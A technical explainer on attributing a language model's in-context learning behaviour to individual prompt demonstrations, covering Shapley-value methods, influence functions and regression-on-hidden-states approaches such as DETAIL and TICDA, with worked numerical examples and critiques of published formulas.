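The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of appearances. With a standard deviation of 0.05, reducing the error from 0.009 to 0.002 takes 625 appearances per candidate instead of 30. At 52 demonstrations per prompt, that requires about 4,800 prompts, or 960,000 runs of the model if each prompt is tested on 200 validation questions.

Chang and Jia worked on an even larger scale. They ran 40,000 to 100,000 prompts per task when they had labeled candidates, so each candidate appeared about 120 to 400 times. The slowest combination of model and task took more than 500 hours on one GPU. They report that their methods need at least 10,000 prompts to perform well, or about 40 appearances per candidate.

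*Long-Context Demonstration Selection Using State Space Models* (2026) still describes running the full model on every candidate subset as requiring a lot of computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Linear-Time Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning via Gradient Estimation*, avoid most of those runs by estimating their results. They run the model on a few reference prompts and compute the gradient of its output, which measures how the output would respond to small changes in the prompt's numerical representation. They use the gradient to estimate the output for other random prompts, then score each demonstration by the average estimated loss of the prompts that contain it. On models with up to 34 billion parameters, they report speed-ups of up to 37.7 times over running the model on every prompt.

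They also report estimation errors below 1%, but these are squared relative errors, so an error of 1% means the output is off by 10%. That could easily exceed the difference between two prompts that share most of their demonstrations. The method also needs access to the model's gradients.

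## What do Shapley values add, and what do they cost?

Leave-one-out measures a demonstration's effect when all the others are in the prompt, and in-context influence compares prompts of one fixed length. The Shapley value covers every length, from the bare instruction to the full prompt. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide what a group earns among its members. A demonstration's Shapley value is its marginal contribution (the change in v when it is added to those already present), averaged over all the orders in which the demonstrations could be added.

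The three film reviews can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.30 | 0 | −0.10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.10 |

Whichever of A and B joins first adds 0.30, and the other then adds nothing. Each joins before the other in half of the orders, so each gets 0.15. Leave-one-out gave both zero because it measures each one's effect only when its near copy is already in the prompt. The three Shapley values add up to 0.20, the gap between the full prompt (0.70) and the bare instruction (0.50). The leave-one-out scores add up to −0.10, although the three demonstrations together helped.

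The average also corrects the opposite error, where leave-one-out counts the same contribution twice. In the arithmetic task, where only the two demonstrations together reveal the rule, leave-one-out gave each of them 0.40. In either order, the first demonstration added contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.40. Each therefore has a Shapley value of 0.20, and the two values sum to the pair's actual contribution of 0.40.

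Many orders lead to the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by the set S of demonstrations that joined before demonstration i:

φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of demonstrations and |S| is the number in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty prompt, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together, so

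φ(A) = 1/3 × 0.30 + 1/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 0.30 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.15.

The definition in the DemoShapley paper by Xie and colleagues leaves out a factor of 1/n. Taken literally, it would multiply every score by n, which would preserve the ranking but make the film-review scores add up to 0.60.

### The four properties

Many other averages of marginal contributions are possible. The usual argument for this one is that no other score has all four of these properties, as *Data Shapley in One Training Run* explains for training data:

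- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two demonstrations that add the same amount to every set of the others get the same score.
- Null player: a demonstration that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Leave-one-out satisfies the last three but not efficiency. Additivity is convenient because the task-level score over 200 queries is the average of the 200 per-query scores, so one set of runs gives both.

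These properties determine the scores only once v has been chosen. On the log-odds scale, the film reviews score 0.67, 0.67 and −0.49, which sum to 0.85, the change in log-odds from the bare instruction to the full prompt. C looks somewhat worse relative to A than it did on the probability scale, but both sets of scores are correct Shapley values.

A demonstration's score also depends on which other demonstrations are included. A would score 0.30 without B, scores 0.15 with it, and would score 0.10 if a third near copy were added. A useful demonstration can therefore score low because it has many near copies, and deleting every low-scoring demonstration could remove all the copies at once.

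The linear datamodel fitted to all eight subsets of the film reviews gave the same three numbers, 0.15, 0.15 and −0.10. This fit produces the Banzhaf value, which *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) describes as the unweighted average of a player's marginal contributions over all sets without that player. The Banzhaf and Shapley values agree whenever the demonstrations interact only in pairs. They differ for three near copies when the first one included adds 0.30 and the rest add nothing. Each copy's Shapley value is 0.10, but its Banzhaf value is 0.075, because the other two are both absent from only one of the four sets in the average. The three Banzhaf values therefore add up to 0.225 rather than 0.30.

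A datamodel's weights depend on α, the probability that each demonstration is included in a sampled prompt. The Shapley value averages equally over all α from 0 to 1, which avoids choosing a single α. Equal averaging is still a choice, and it gives prompts with one demonstration as much total weight as prompts with twenty.

### A prompt has an order of its own

So far, "order" has meant the order in which demonstrations join the calculation. *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) calls averaging over all these orders a reasonable approach when the participants have no natural order. Demonstrations do have a natural order, the one in which they appear in the prompt, so four of them form 16 sets but 65 prompts: 1 with no demonstrations, 4 with one, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four.

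Game theorists have studied games in which order matters. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) defines a value function on all ordered subsets, which is the kind of function a prompt requires. The four properties no longer determine a single score, because, as *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) explains, a player's marginal contribution now depends on where the player is placed in the sequence. *Implementation and Computation of a Value for Generalized Characteristic Function Games* counts two main extensions of the Shapley value to such games, one from 1994 and one from 1997. The 1994 version, by Nowak and Radzik, always places the new player last.

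A prompt with only A and C shows how much the choice matters. In the film-review table, v for this pair is 0.70, averaged over both orders. Suppose v is 0.60 when C comes last, next to the query, and 0.80 when A comes last. The values for A alone (0.80), C alone (0.40) and neither (0.50) stay the same.

| How the calculation treats prompt order | A | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the order A, C | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
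| Average v over both orders | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Always put the newcomer last | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.20 |

The scores in the first row explain the prompt the model received, whose value of 0.60 is 0.10 above the bare instruction. The scores in the other two rows explain an average of 0.70, which neither prompt produced. Averaging over orders makes the scores describe what a demonstration contributes to a randomly shuffled prompt. The order should stay fixed when the goal is to explain a single answer.

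*PIAST* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2025) keeps the demonstrations in a fixed prompt order when estimating Shapley values. The system writes its own demonstrations for a task and improves them in rounds. Each round estimates Shapley values, then replaces, drops or keeps the demonstration with the lowest value, whichever gives the best accuracy. The calculation adds demonstrations in random order, but every subset goes into the prompt in the order the system will use later. Batorski and Swoboda want scores for the order they will deploy, since their search never reorders the demonstrations.

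### DemoShapley, step by step

DemoShapley instead samples the order of the prompt too. Xie and colleagues adapted it from Data Shapley, a 2019 method for valuing training data, and the procedure goes like this:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on a development set with only the instruction.
2. Draw K demonstrations at random from the candidates and shuffle them.
3. Append them to the prompt one at a time, and measure accuracy on the same development set after each.
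4. Treat each change in accuracy as the marginal contribution of the demonstration just added. If the change is larger than a threshold μ, use it to update that demonstration's running mean.
5. Repeat with new draws until the scores converge or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Each shuffled sequence gives a marginal contribution for every demonstration in it, so sampling sequences takes far less computation than evaluating every subset. If K is smaller than the pool size, though, the average covers only prompts of up to K demonstrations and is not the Shapley value for the whole pool.

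The procedure decides when to stop using the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between separate sampling runs with the variation within each run. The statistic approaches 1 as the runs come to agree, and Xie and colleagues stop at 1.005. It measures noise relative to the spread of a demonstration's own marginal contributions, so two demonstrations with similar scores could both meet the threshold while their ranking is still uncertain.

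Beta-DemoShapley adds weights that favor short prompts. Xie and colleagues argue that a demonstration changes little once many others are present, so the later measurements have trouble telling demonstrations apart. The weight for the demonstration in position j is

w(j) = C(n − 1, j − 1) × n × B(j + β − 1, n − j + α) / B(α, β),

where C counts combinations, B is the Beta function, n is the number of candidates, and α and β are settings (this α is unrelated to the inclusion probability above). With α = β = 1 every weight is 1, which gives plain DemoShapley. With α = 2, β = 1 and three film reviews, the weights are 1.5 for the first to join, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third. A and B then score 0.20 each and C still scores −0.10.

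These scores add up to 0.30, not 0.20, so the weighting doesn't satisfy efficiency. That may be acceptable if the final prompt will be short, but for a prompt of twenty demonstrations, the weighting emphasizes comparisons the user will never face.

The weights also depend on pool size, because n counts the candidates, not the demonstrations in a prompt. With the same α and β, a pool of 100 candidates, and prompts of ten demonstrations, the weight falls only from 1.98 for the first position to 1.80 for the tenth. Beta-DemoShapley would then nearly double every score and barely favor short prompts, so a stronger preference for them needs a larger α.

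### Two side effects of the published algorithm

Step 3 always puts the new demonstration last, right before the query. DemoShapley is therefore a sampled version of Nowak and Radzik's 1994 value. Xie and colleagues write that averaging over permutations marginalizes the effects of position, but it does so only partly. The number of demonstrations that come before a given one varies between samples, but DemoShapley always scores it right before the query. If the model has a recency bias, meaning that demonstrations near the query have more effect, DemoShapley scores each one at its most influential position. In the table above, this raised A from 0.30 to 0.35 and lowered C from −0.10 to −0.15.

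Inserting each new demonstration at a random position would remove the effect. Averaging over random orders of the other demonstrations then gives exactly the Shapley values of the order-averaged v. However, the prompt no longer grows only at the end, so the model can reuse less of its earlier computation.

The threshold in step 4 causes a larger distortion. In the published algorithm, the counter for a demonstration goes up only when the change exceeds μ, so smaller changes don't enter the mean. Suppose a demonstration raises accuracy by 0.10 in one prompt and does nothing in nine others. Its average contribution is 0.01, but the running mean is 0.10.

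For the film reviews, any μ below 0.10 would discard the three orders in which A adds nothing. A and B would each score 0.30 instead of 0.15, and the scores would add up to 0.50 when the real gap is 0.20. Near copies would each get full credit, the error that averaging over orders should prevent. More sampling doesn't help, because the running mean converges to the average of only the large changes. Even μ = 0 would skip changes of exactly zero, which are common when v is accuracy on a few hundred questions.

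An easy fix is to count a small change as zero and still raise the counter, as Data Shapley's original truncation does. It stops adding examples once performance is close to that of the full set, and records zero for the rest of the sequence. Stopping early also saves model runs, whereas DemoShapley's published loop measures accuracy after every addition, whatever the threshold.

### What an estimate costs

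Estimating Shapley values for 20 demonstrations with 100 sampled permutations and 200 queries takes 100 × 20 × 200 = 400,000 model runs, plus 200 for the bare instruction. Leave-one-out on the same prompt takes 21 × 200 = 4,200 runs. An exact Shapley calculation with a fixed order would need all 1,048,576 subsets, or about 210 million runs.

Reusing stored keys and values saves more computation here than it does for leave-one-out if each new demonstration goes at the end, because every prompt then begins with the entire previous one. With 20 demonstrations, storage reduces the work for one permutation from processing 210 demonstrations (1 + 2 + … + 20) per query to processing 20 in total for all queries, and nearly all the remaining work is processing the queries themselves. Batorski and Swoboda share the stored prefix between queries and score prompts on small random subsets of the data.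 Constructing a prompt with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one GPU took about 24 minutes for medical questions and 80 minutes for mathematics.

A's marginal contribution is 0.30 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so its standard deviation is 0.15. Sampling 100 permutations therefore still leaves a standard error of 0.015, a tenth of A's score, even if v has no noise. If the order of the prompt is fixed, the sampled scores always add up to the right total because the marginal contributions in each permutation do, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual scores are accurate.

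A large pool of candidates requires even more runs. If each permutation draws ten demonstrations from 100 candidates, 100 permutations include each candidate only about ten times. Including each one about 100 times takes 1,000 permutations and two million runs.

Such scores can be very noisy, as a robotics study shows. In *Similar Is Not Useful*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a robot-control model that takes demonstrations in its context. They didn't compute Shapley values, but fitted a regression much like a datamodel to results from 60 random sets of five demonstrations per task, with ten attempts per set. This took 600 attempts and about 8.4 GPU-hours per task. Scores from one half of the starting positions had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with scores from the other half. Even so, across 19 tasks, the model succeeded in 66.4% of new attempts with the five highest-scored demonstrations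 and 43.8% with the five lowest-scored. Scores can therefore separate a strong group from a weak one even when they are almost useless for ranking two individual demonstrations.

In PIAST, Batorski and Swoboda tested what the extra computation gains by replacing the Shapley estimate with leave-one-out and changing nothing else. Average accuracy over seven text classification datasets fell from 81.5% to 80.5%. Almost all of the difference came from one dataset, where the task is to tell subjective sentences from objective ones and accuracy fell from 75.9% to 69.7%. On the other six, the average difference was about 0.1 points, and leave-one-out did slightly better on two of them. Batorski and Swoboda suggest that the starting demonstrations for those six were mostly good, so small corrections were enough. With only three runs per dataset, the comparison shows that Shapley values can help when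 the initial demonstrations are poor, but not how often that happens.

### Valuing whole prompts

*Prompt Valuation based on Shapley Values* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies Shapley values to two kinds of group. The first consists of prompt templates. BERT, a small language model, runs separately with each template, and a vote over its predictions decides the label. This group is a set, because the order of the votes doesn't matter. The second consists of demonstrations with worked reasoning in a single prompt for GPT-3.5-turbo, where order matters again. In both cases, v is accuracy on a validation set.

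After estimating the values, they added demonstrations one at a time, from the highest value to the lowest. On AQuA, a set of arithmetic word problems, two of the four demonstrations did better than all four, and on a task about dates, three did better than six. The best accuracy was 64.2% on AQuA, compared with 55.5% for the standard prompt, and 71.8% on dates, compared with 69.1%. Reporting only the best accuracy favors the method somewhat, especially if they used the same questions to choose the number of demonstrations. With only four demonstrations, they could also have tested all 16 subsets directly, without estimating Shapley values.

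Voting can involve hundreds of templates, so Liu, Liu and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict a template's Shapley value from its embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). They trained it on Shapley values that they had already estimated. For 100 new templates, predictions from the best combination of embedding and regression had a correlation of 0.74 with values from long sampling runs. The method relies on similar prompts having similar values, which they prove under a smoothness assumption on v.

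They don't recommend the predictor for large language models, because it requires too much computation and there are usually too few prompts to train it. It probably has a further problem with labeled demonstrations. Changing one label word hardly changes the meaning of the whole text, so the review "A joy from start to finish" would have a similar embedding with either label, even though the two versions could have opposite effects on the model.

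### Keeping only the one-shot comparisons

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, cut the calculation down to its first step. They keep only v({j}) − v(none), the effect of a single demonstration on the bare prompt. Their aim is to find bad records in large datasets used for training and evaluating models. For each record, the method does the following:

1. Find the 15 records whose questions are most similar.
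2. Measure the log-probability of the record's own answer with no demonstration.
3. Measure it again with each of the 15 neighbors as the only demonstration.
4. Credit each neighbor with the change it caused.

A record's score as a demonstration is its average credit across all the records that have it as a neighbor, rescaled relative to its surroundings. The calculation takes 16 forward passes per record. Song and colleagues scored 160,800 records in 9.7 GPU-hours with a 9-billion-parameter model.

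Song and colleagues compared these one-shot effects with sampled Shapley values for 200 target records. Each Shapley estimate used 20 permutations of the target's 15 neighbors, which took 301 passes per target. The rank correlation was positive for every target and averaged 0.66. They call this close to the Shapley estimator's agreement with itself, which was 0.73 when the permutations were split into two sets of ten.

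That comparison is too generous to the shortcut, because two noisy halves agree less well with each other than a perfect score would agree with the full estimate. By the standard correction (the Spearman–Brown formula), exact Shapley values would correlate with the 20-permutation estimates at roughly 0.92. The shortcut's average of 0.66 is a good result for a nineteenth of the computation, but it indicates that the shortcut loses real information, beyond what noise in the estimates would explain.

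It misses every interaction between demonstrations. A and B, which are near copies, would each score 0.30 because they never appear together. The two arithmetic demonstrations would each score zero, since neither helps alone. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* describes the same limitation for training data. Its first-order scores treat each data point separately, and the method needs a second-order term to lower the score of a point that has many similar copies.

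A record's score also averages its effects on many different neighbors, measured with that record as the only demonstration. It doesn't show what the record did as one of ten demonstrations in the prompt for a particular query.

For a single prompt, one can combine the one-shot effect, which measures a demonstration's contribution when it is added before all the others, with leave-one-out, which measures its contribution when it is added after them.

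| | One-shot effect | Leave-one-out | Average of the two | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Each arithmetic demonstration | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the order is fixed and demonstrations interact only in pairs, a demonstration's Shapley value is exactly the average of its effect when added to an empty prompt and its effect when removed from the full prompt. Computing this average for all n demonstrations takes 2n + 2 prompts. For twenty demonstrations, that is 42 prompts, or 8,400 runs on 200 queries, compared with 400,000 for full sampling. The shortcut fails when larger groups interact. Three near copies, for example, would each get 0.15 instead of 0.10, so their scores would add up to 0.45 when the real gap between v(all) and v(none) is 0.30. This mismatch is easy to detect because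 v(all) and v(none) are already measured, and it means that the prompt needs full sampling.

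## Can influence be computed from the model's internal states?

All the methods so far change the prompt and run the model again. An influence function instead estimates how a prediction would change if one example counted slightly more, and it can score every example from a single run.

### The classical influence function

Training a model means finding weights θ that minimize the average loss L (a measure of error) over N examples. Suppose that one example z gets a small extra weight ε:

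θ(ε) = argmin over θ of (1/N) × [L(z₁; θ) + … + L(z_N; θ)] + ε L(z; θ).

Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution*, set out the standard result, which follows a 2017 paper by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang. Near ε = 0, the weights change at the rate

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The gradient ∇L(z) points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. The Hessian H holds the second derivatives of the average loss, which describe how sharply it curves. Because H is inverted, the weights move furthest in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, and moving in those directions raises the loss on the other examples only a little.

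Multiplying this change by the gradient of the loss on a query gives the change in the query's loss. *DETAIL* reverses the sign so that a positive score marks a helpful example:

influence of z on the query = ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Deleting z is the same as setting ε to −1/N, so the formula also approximates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The approximation is worse when a single example strongly affects the fit.

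The inverse Hessian is the hard part to compute for a network with billions of weights. *OptiSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, calls this step intractable for large language models and fragile in deep networks. An alternative that needs less computation leaves out the Hessian and takes the inner product of the two gradients.

A more basic problem with a prompt is that the demonstrations don't change the model's weights, so there is no θ(ε) to differentiate. One could still compute the gradient of the model's loss on a film review, but that gradient describes the effect of fine-tuning on the review. The formula applies only to parameters that the demonstrations determine.

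### Does a transformer fit a regression to its demonstrations?

Such parameters may exist implicitly. According to one hypothesis, a transformer's layers fit a small model to the demonstrations as they process them, then apply that model to the query.

A simplified attention layer shows how this could work. Take a linear model that predicts y from an input x, start with all its weights at zero, and take one step of gradient descent on the squared error over n demonstrations. With step size η, the prediction for a query x_q is then

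(η/n) × [y₁(x₁ · x_q) + … + yₙ(xₙ · x_q)].

An attention layer adds up the value vectors of earlier tokens, weighting each by how well its key matches the query token. Without softmax, which normalizes these weights, the result is a sum of terms vᵢ(kᵢ · q). If the keys hold the inputs and the values hold the labels, this is the same calculation, up to the factor η/n. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues published weights that make a linear attention layer do this.

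Training can also produce such weights. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes experiments in which transformers trained on linear regression problems emulated gradient descent and ridge regression (regression with a penalty on large weights). It also describes a proof that the best one-layer linear model takes one step of gradient descent with rescaled directions, and that further layers can take further steps. This is good evidence about small models trained only on regression problems.

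The published construction is much weaker evidence about a language model trained on ordinary text. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) compared it with LLaMA 7B. At LLaMA's size, the construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, but LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. One of the construction's fixed weights also depends on the number of demonstrations and becomes infinite when there are none.

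Shen and colleagues then compared prompting LLaMA with fine-tuning it on the same demonstrations. Ordinary gradient descent ignores the order of the examples because it averages over all of them, but the prompted model's output varied a lot across ten orderings of eight demonstrations. It even varied more than the output of models fine-tuned with order-sensitive versions of gradient descent. The ten most likely next tokens also overlapped less between the prompted and fine-tuned models than between two prompts with different orderings. Fine-tuning on eight demonstrations reached only 42% accuracy on AG News, a news-topic classification task, and needed 512 to reach 69%.

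These tests fine-tuned either the whole model or one matrix in a single layer, so they can't rule out a small regression elsewhere in the network. Shen and colleagues say that searching every possible sub-model was infeasible.

In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) distinguish the claim that prompting mimics fine-tuning the transformer itself from the claim that the transformer runs gradient descent on a small inner model, which often goes by the same name. They tested the first claim on a model with 1.3 billion parameters by checking whether prompting and fine-tuning changed the attention layers' outputs in the same direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was only 0.04 to 0.17 across five datasets. A network with random weights, which can't learn in context, scored as high or higher on four of the five.

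Fine-tuning and in-context learning also differ in how information flows between layers. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on all the layers after it, but when a model processes a prompt, each layer can use only the output of earlier layers. A version of gradient descent that respects this limit raised the average similarity from 0.10 to 0.17 across six datasets, which is still low.

Most of the negative evidence therefore concerns the claim about fine-tuning, and a score based on an inner regression doesn't depend on that claim. But the direct evidence for an inner regression comes from small models, and there are other accounts of how large models learn in context. *When Context Sticks* (2026) cites a comparison of several language models in which few-shot learning in the larger ones depended mainly on attention heads that carry function vectors, the internal directions that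 represent a task. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) cites work that reconstructed language models' predictions from their attention weights with high accuracy. In that account, the prediction is roughly an average of the demonstrations' labels, weighted by their similarity to the query. This supports some kind of regression in large models, though not necessarily one fitted by gradient descent.

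### Do in-context effects follow gradients?

For attribution, the mechanism matters less than whether a gradient can predict a demonstration's effect in a prompt. Jiao and colleagues tested this with in-context probing, which scores an example by the share of 100 test questions on which using it as the only demonstration makes the right answer more likely. They compared these scores with the inner product of two gradients, one for the example and one for the test question, both taken with respect to the model's actual weights.

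| Examples to score | Correlation, Pythia 1B | Correlation, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions (same task type as the test) | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Questions | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured web and book text | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The two scores agree fairly well when the example and the test question are both instructions, and hardly at all otherwise. To find out why, Jiao and colleagues also took one training step on each example and measured the change in the test answers' likelihood. The gradient scores predicted this change well for every kind of text, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.88. The disagreement across task types therefore comes from the difference between training on an example and putting it in the prompt.

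Demonstrations in a few-shot prompt normally share a task with the query, which is the favorable case. Even then, the correlation could have another cause. Each score is an average over 100 test questions, and a clear, well-written example might score high on both measures even if prompting is unrelated to gradient descent.

The number of demonstrations is a bigger problem. In a separate experiment, Jiao and colleagues put between 1 and 40 demonstrations in the prompt of a 9.5-million-parameter transformer trained on linear functions. Even in this simple setting, the link between the two scores broke down as they added demonstrations. The researchers suggest that demonstrations may have different effects in a group than alone.

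In-context probing also takes less compute than the gradients it approximates, needing 10 GPU-hours rather than 90 to score the 52,000 examples in the instruction dataset. There is therefore little reason to score demonstrations with gradients of the model's own weights.

### How DETAIL computes a score

*DETAIL*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, leaves the model's weights alone. It fits a separate regression to the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each token, and applies the influence function to that regression:

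1. Run the model once on the full prompt.
2. For each demonstration, take the hidden state mᵢ of the last token before the label, from a middle layer. In the film-review prompt, this token is the arrow.
3. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the labels yᵢ from the hidden states.
4. Compute the gradient of the regression's loss for each demonstration and for the query.
5. Combine the gradients with the inverse Hessian.

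The token before the label is a natural choice because information tends to flow from the words of an input toward its label. At that point, the model has processed the review but not its label, so the regression has to connect the two. Using the label's own hidden state also worked in deletion tests.

With the hidden states as the rows of a matrix M, and K = MᵀM, the regression minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty λ‖β‖². Its weights are

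β = (K + λI)⁻¹ Mᵀy.

The gradient for demonstration i, leaving out a constant factor of 2, is

gᵢ = (mᵢ · β − yᵢ) mᵢ + λβ,

and the scores are

influence on the query = n × g_qᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ

self-influence = n × gᵢᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ gᵢ.

The paper's equations are inconsistent about λ. Its Hessian includes the penalty once per demonstration, which gives K + nλI, but its final score uses K + λI. The formulas above use K + λI, which counts the penalty once for the whole prompt, as the paper's algorithm does. The algorithm also drops the leading factor n, which doesn't affect the ranking of demonstrations within a prompt.

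The penalty is necessary because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and a regression with thousands of weights can fit twenty labels perfectly in infinitely many ways. The paper offers no general rule for setting λ. It uses λ = 1 to measure influence on queries in language models, 0.01 for a small custom transformer, and 10⁻⁹ to look for wrong labels.

DETAIL's scores change with the order of the demonstrations, unlike an ordinary ridge regression, which ignores the order of its data. This is because each hidden state depends on the text before it. To compute self-influence, DETAIL reuses each demonstration's hidden state from its original position instead of moving the demonstration to the end of the prompt and treating it as the query. This keeps the position fixed and requires only one run for all the demonstrations.

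### What it costs

After the model has run, the most computationally demanding step is inverting a matrix with one row and column per hidden-state dimension. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions, and the computation grows with roughly the cube of that number. DETAIL therefore multiplies the hidden states by a random matrix to reduce them to about 1,000 dimensions. For twenty demonstrations, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that some reduction to 1,000 dimensions keeps every squared distance between their hidden states within about 16% of its original value.

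On one task, the calculation took about 0.3 seconds for up to 1,000 dimensions and much longer beyond that, while accuracy at finding wrong labels stopped improving at around 1,000. In the same tests, DETAIL was about ten times faster than leave-one-out. Scoring twenty demonstrations against twenty validation queries took 5 to 10 seconds on one GPU.

With so few demonstrations, the random reduction isn't strictly necessary. DETAIL already finds β by inverting a matrix with one row per demonstration, and a standard identity would let it compute the rest of the score the same way.

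### The film reviews as a regression

Suppose that the hidden state before each label is just the number 1 for all three film reviews. Code "Positive" as 1 and "Negative" as −1, and set λ to 1. The labels are then 1, 1 and −1, K is 3, and the fitted weight is

β = (1 + 1 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.25.

The regression predicts a weakly positive 0.25 for every review. The query, "Wonderful cast", also has a feature of 1 and a label of 1, so its gradient is (0.25 − 1) + 0.25 = −0.50.

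| Review | Label | Prediction minus label | Gradient | Self-influence | Influence on the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| B | 1 | −0.75 | −0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| C | −1 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.69 | −0.56 |

For C, the self-influence is 3 × 1.50 × 1.50/4 = 1.69, and the influence on the query is 3 × (−0.50) × 1.50/4 = −0.56. C, the mislabeled review, stands out on both scores.

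But self-influence measures how much a demonstration disagrees with the others, whether or not its label is correct. If all three reviews were really negative, only C's label would be correct, yet C would still score 1.69 because the regression's features and labels would be the same. Correct labels will therefore look suspicious in a prompt where most labels are wrong, and so will a correct example of a rare case.

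Computing influence on a query requires the query's label, which has to come from outside the model. If the query's true label were −1, A and B would each score −0.56 and C would score 1.69.

The example also shows how the regression can differ from the model. In the invented film-review values, deleting A left the model's answer unchanged because B was still there. Deleting A from the regression leaves one positive and one negative label, and the prediction falls from 0.25 to 0, so the regression attributes an effect to A that A doesn't have in the model.

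### A stand-in for the model

DETAIL never checks that the model's prediction matches the regression's, so the scores explain the model only if the model and the regression respond to demonstrations in similar ways. One likely difference is prior knowledge. Without demonstrations, the regression predicts 0 for everything, but a language model may still label "Wonderful cast" as positive.

The experiments in *DETAIL* removed most of this difference by replacing the labels with meaningless letters from A to E. A model's training doesn't indicate that A stands for positive reviews, so the model has to learn this from the prompt. This is a sensible way to test a theory of learning from demonstrations, but the results may not carry over to prompts with ordinary label words, where the regression could attribute to the demonstrations something the model had already learned in training.

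The paper first tested a small transformer trained to learn letter labels for handwritten digits, then language models from 2023, mainly Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 13B. In both settings, deleting the highest-scored demonstrations reduced accuracy more than deleting the lowest-scored ones. The scores also worked well for reordering and selecting demonstrations and for finding wrong labels, and scores from Vicuna were somewhat useful for prompting GPT-3.5.

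None of this shows that the models run gradient descent. Deleting demonstrations by score also had the expected effect on Mamba 2.8B, which has no attention layers, although results on other tasks were inconsistent. A regression on hidden states can be useful simply because a model gives similar hidden states to inputs it treats alike.

### TICDA and tabular models

*TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same idea to tabular foundation models, which are transformers that predict a missing value in a table from labeled rows in their context. Each labeled row is a demonstration. There can be thousands of rows, often far more than the number of dimensions in each hidden state.

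TICDA also fits a ridge regression to hidden states. Let rᵢ be the regression's prediction for demonstration i minus its label. With a single number as the label, the scores are

influence on the query = [m_qᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ mᵢ] × r_q × rᵢ

self-influence = hᵢ × rᵢ².

Here hᵢ = mᵢᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹mᵢ is the demonstration's leverage, as in Cook's distance. A demonstration has high self-influence if its label is far from the prediction and it strongly affected that prediction.

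The gradients in these formulas don't include the term λβ, which DETAIL adds to every demonstration's gradient. The regression has only one penalty, but DETAIL treats the full penalty as part of each demonstration's loss. As Benihaddadene and colleagues show, DETAIL's score therefore estimates the effect of removing both the demonstration and the penalty, while TICDA's estimates the effect of removing only the demonstration.

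They prove that the extra term can change the ranking of demonstrations. To see how, we can extend the film-review example by giving each review a second feature that no other review has. This is closer to a real prompt, where there are more dimensions than demonstrations. The features become (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), with the same labels and λ = 1.

| Self-influence | A | B | C |
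|---|---|---|---|
| DETAIL, one shared feature | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.69 |
| TICDA, one shared feature | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| DETAIL, with extra features | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| TICDA, with extra features | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

With the extra features, DETAIL's formula gives the mislabeled review the lowest self-influence. More generally, if the hidden states are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), a demonstration's self-influence in DETAIL becomes proportional to the sum of the *other* demonstrations' squared errors as λ approaches zero, so the one with the largest error gets the lowest score.

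DETAIL was still good at finding wrong labels with λ = 10⁻⁹, and the exact formula doesn't explain why. Rounding error might play a part, because adding 10⁻⁹ to a number near 1 leaves it unchanged in standard 32-bit arithmetic.

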